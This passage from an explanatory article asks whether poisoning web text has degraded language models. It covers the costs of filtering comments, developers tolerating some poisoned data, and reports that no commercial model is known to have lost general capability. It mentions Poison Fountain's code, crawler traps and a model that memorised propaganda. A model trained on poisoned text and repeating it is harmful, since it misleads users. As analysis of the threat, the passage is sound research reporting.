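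False alarms would probably most affect unusual human writing and languages with little text online. Removing all comments would protect against the attack that Graf and colleagues studied, but it would also remove corrections, practical advice and everyday conversation.

Developers may tolerate some poison for this reason. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University in Australia, told AdNews that AI companies accept the false posts on Reddit because the rest of the site provides grammar, vocabulary and jargon. Mohri and colleagues found that their larger models benefited from shuffled pages, which supports this choice. No one seems to have measured whether poisoning campaigns have made developers discard more good text.

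### Has any model become worse?

No report published by December 2026 seems to describe a commercial model whose general performance fell because of text planted on the web. The public cases, such as the hot-dog champion and the rabies story, are failures of retrieval. In the case of DFRLab's RT article, a model memorised one piece of propaganda during training, but this doesn't show that the model became less capable.

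A small degradation in a commercial model could have gone unnoticed, because outsiders have no version trained without the poisoned text to compare it with. No developer appears to have published a comparison of small models trained with and without Poison Fountain's code or the output of crawler traps.
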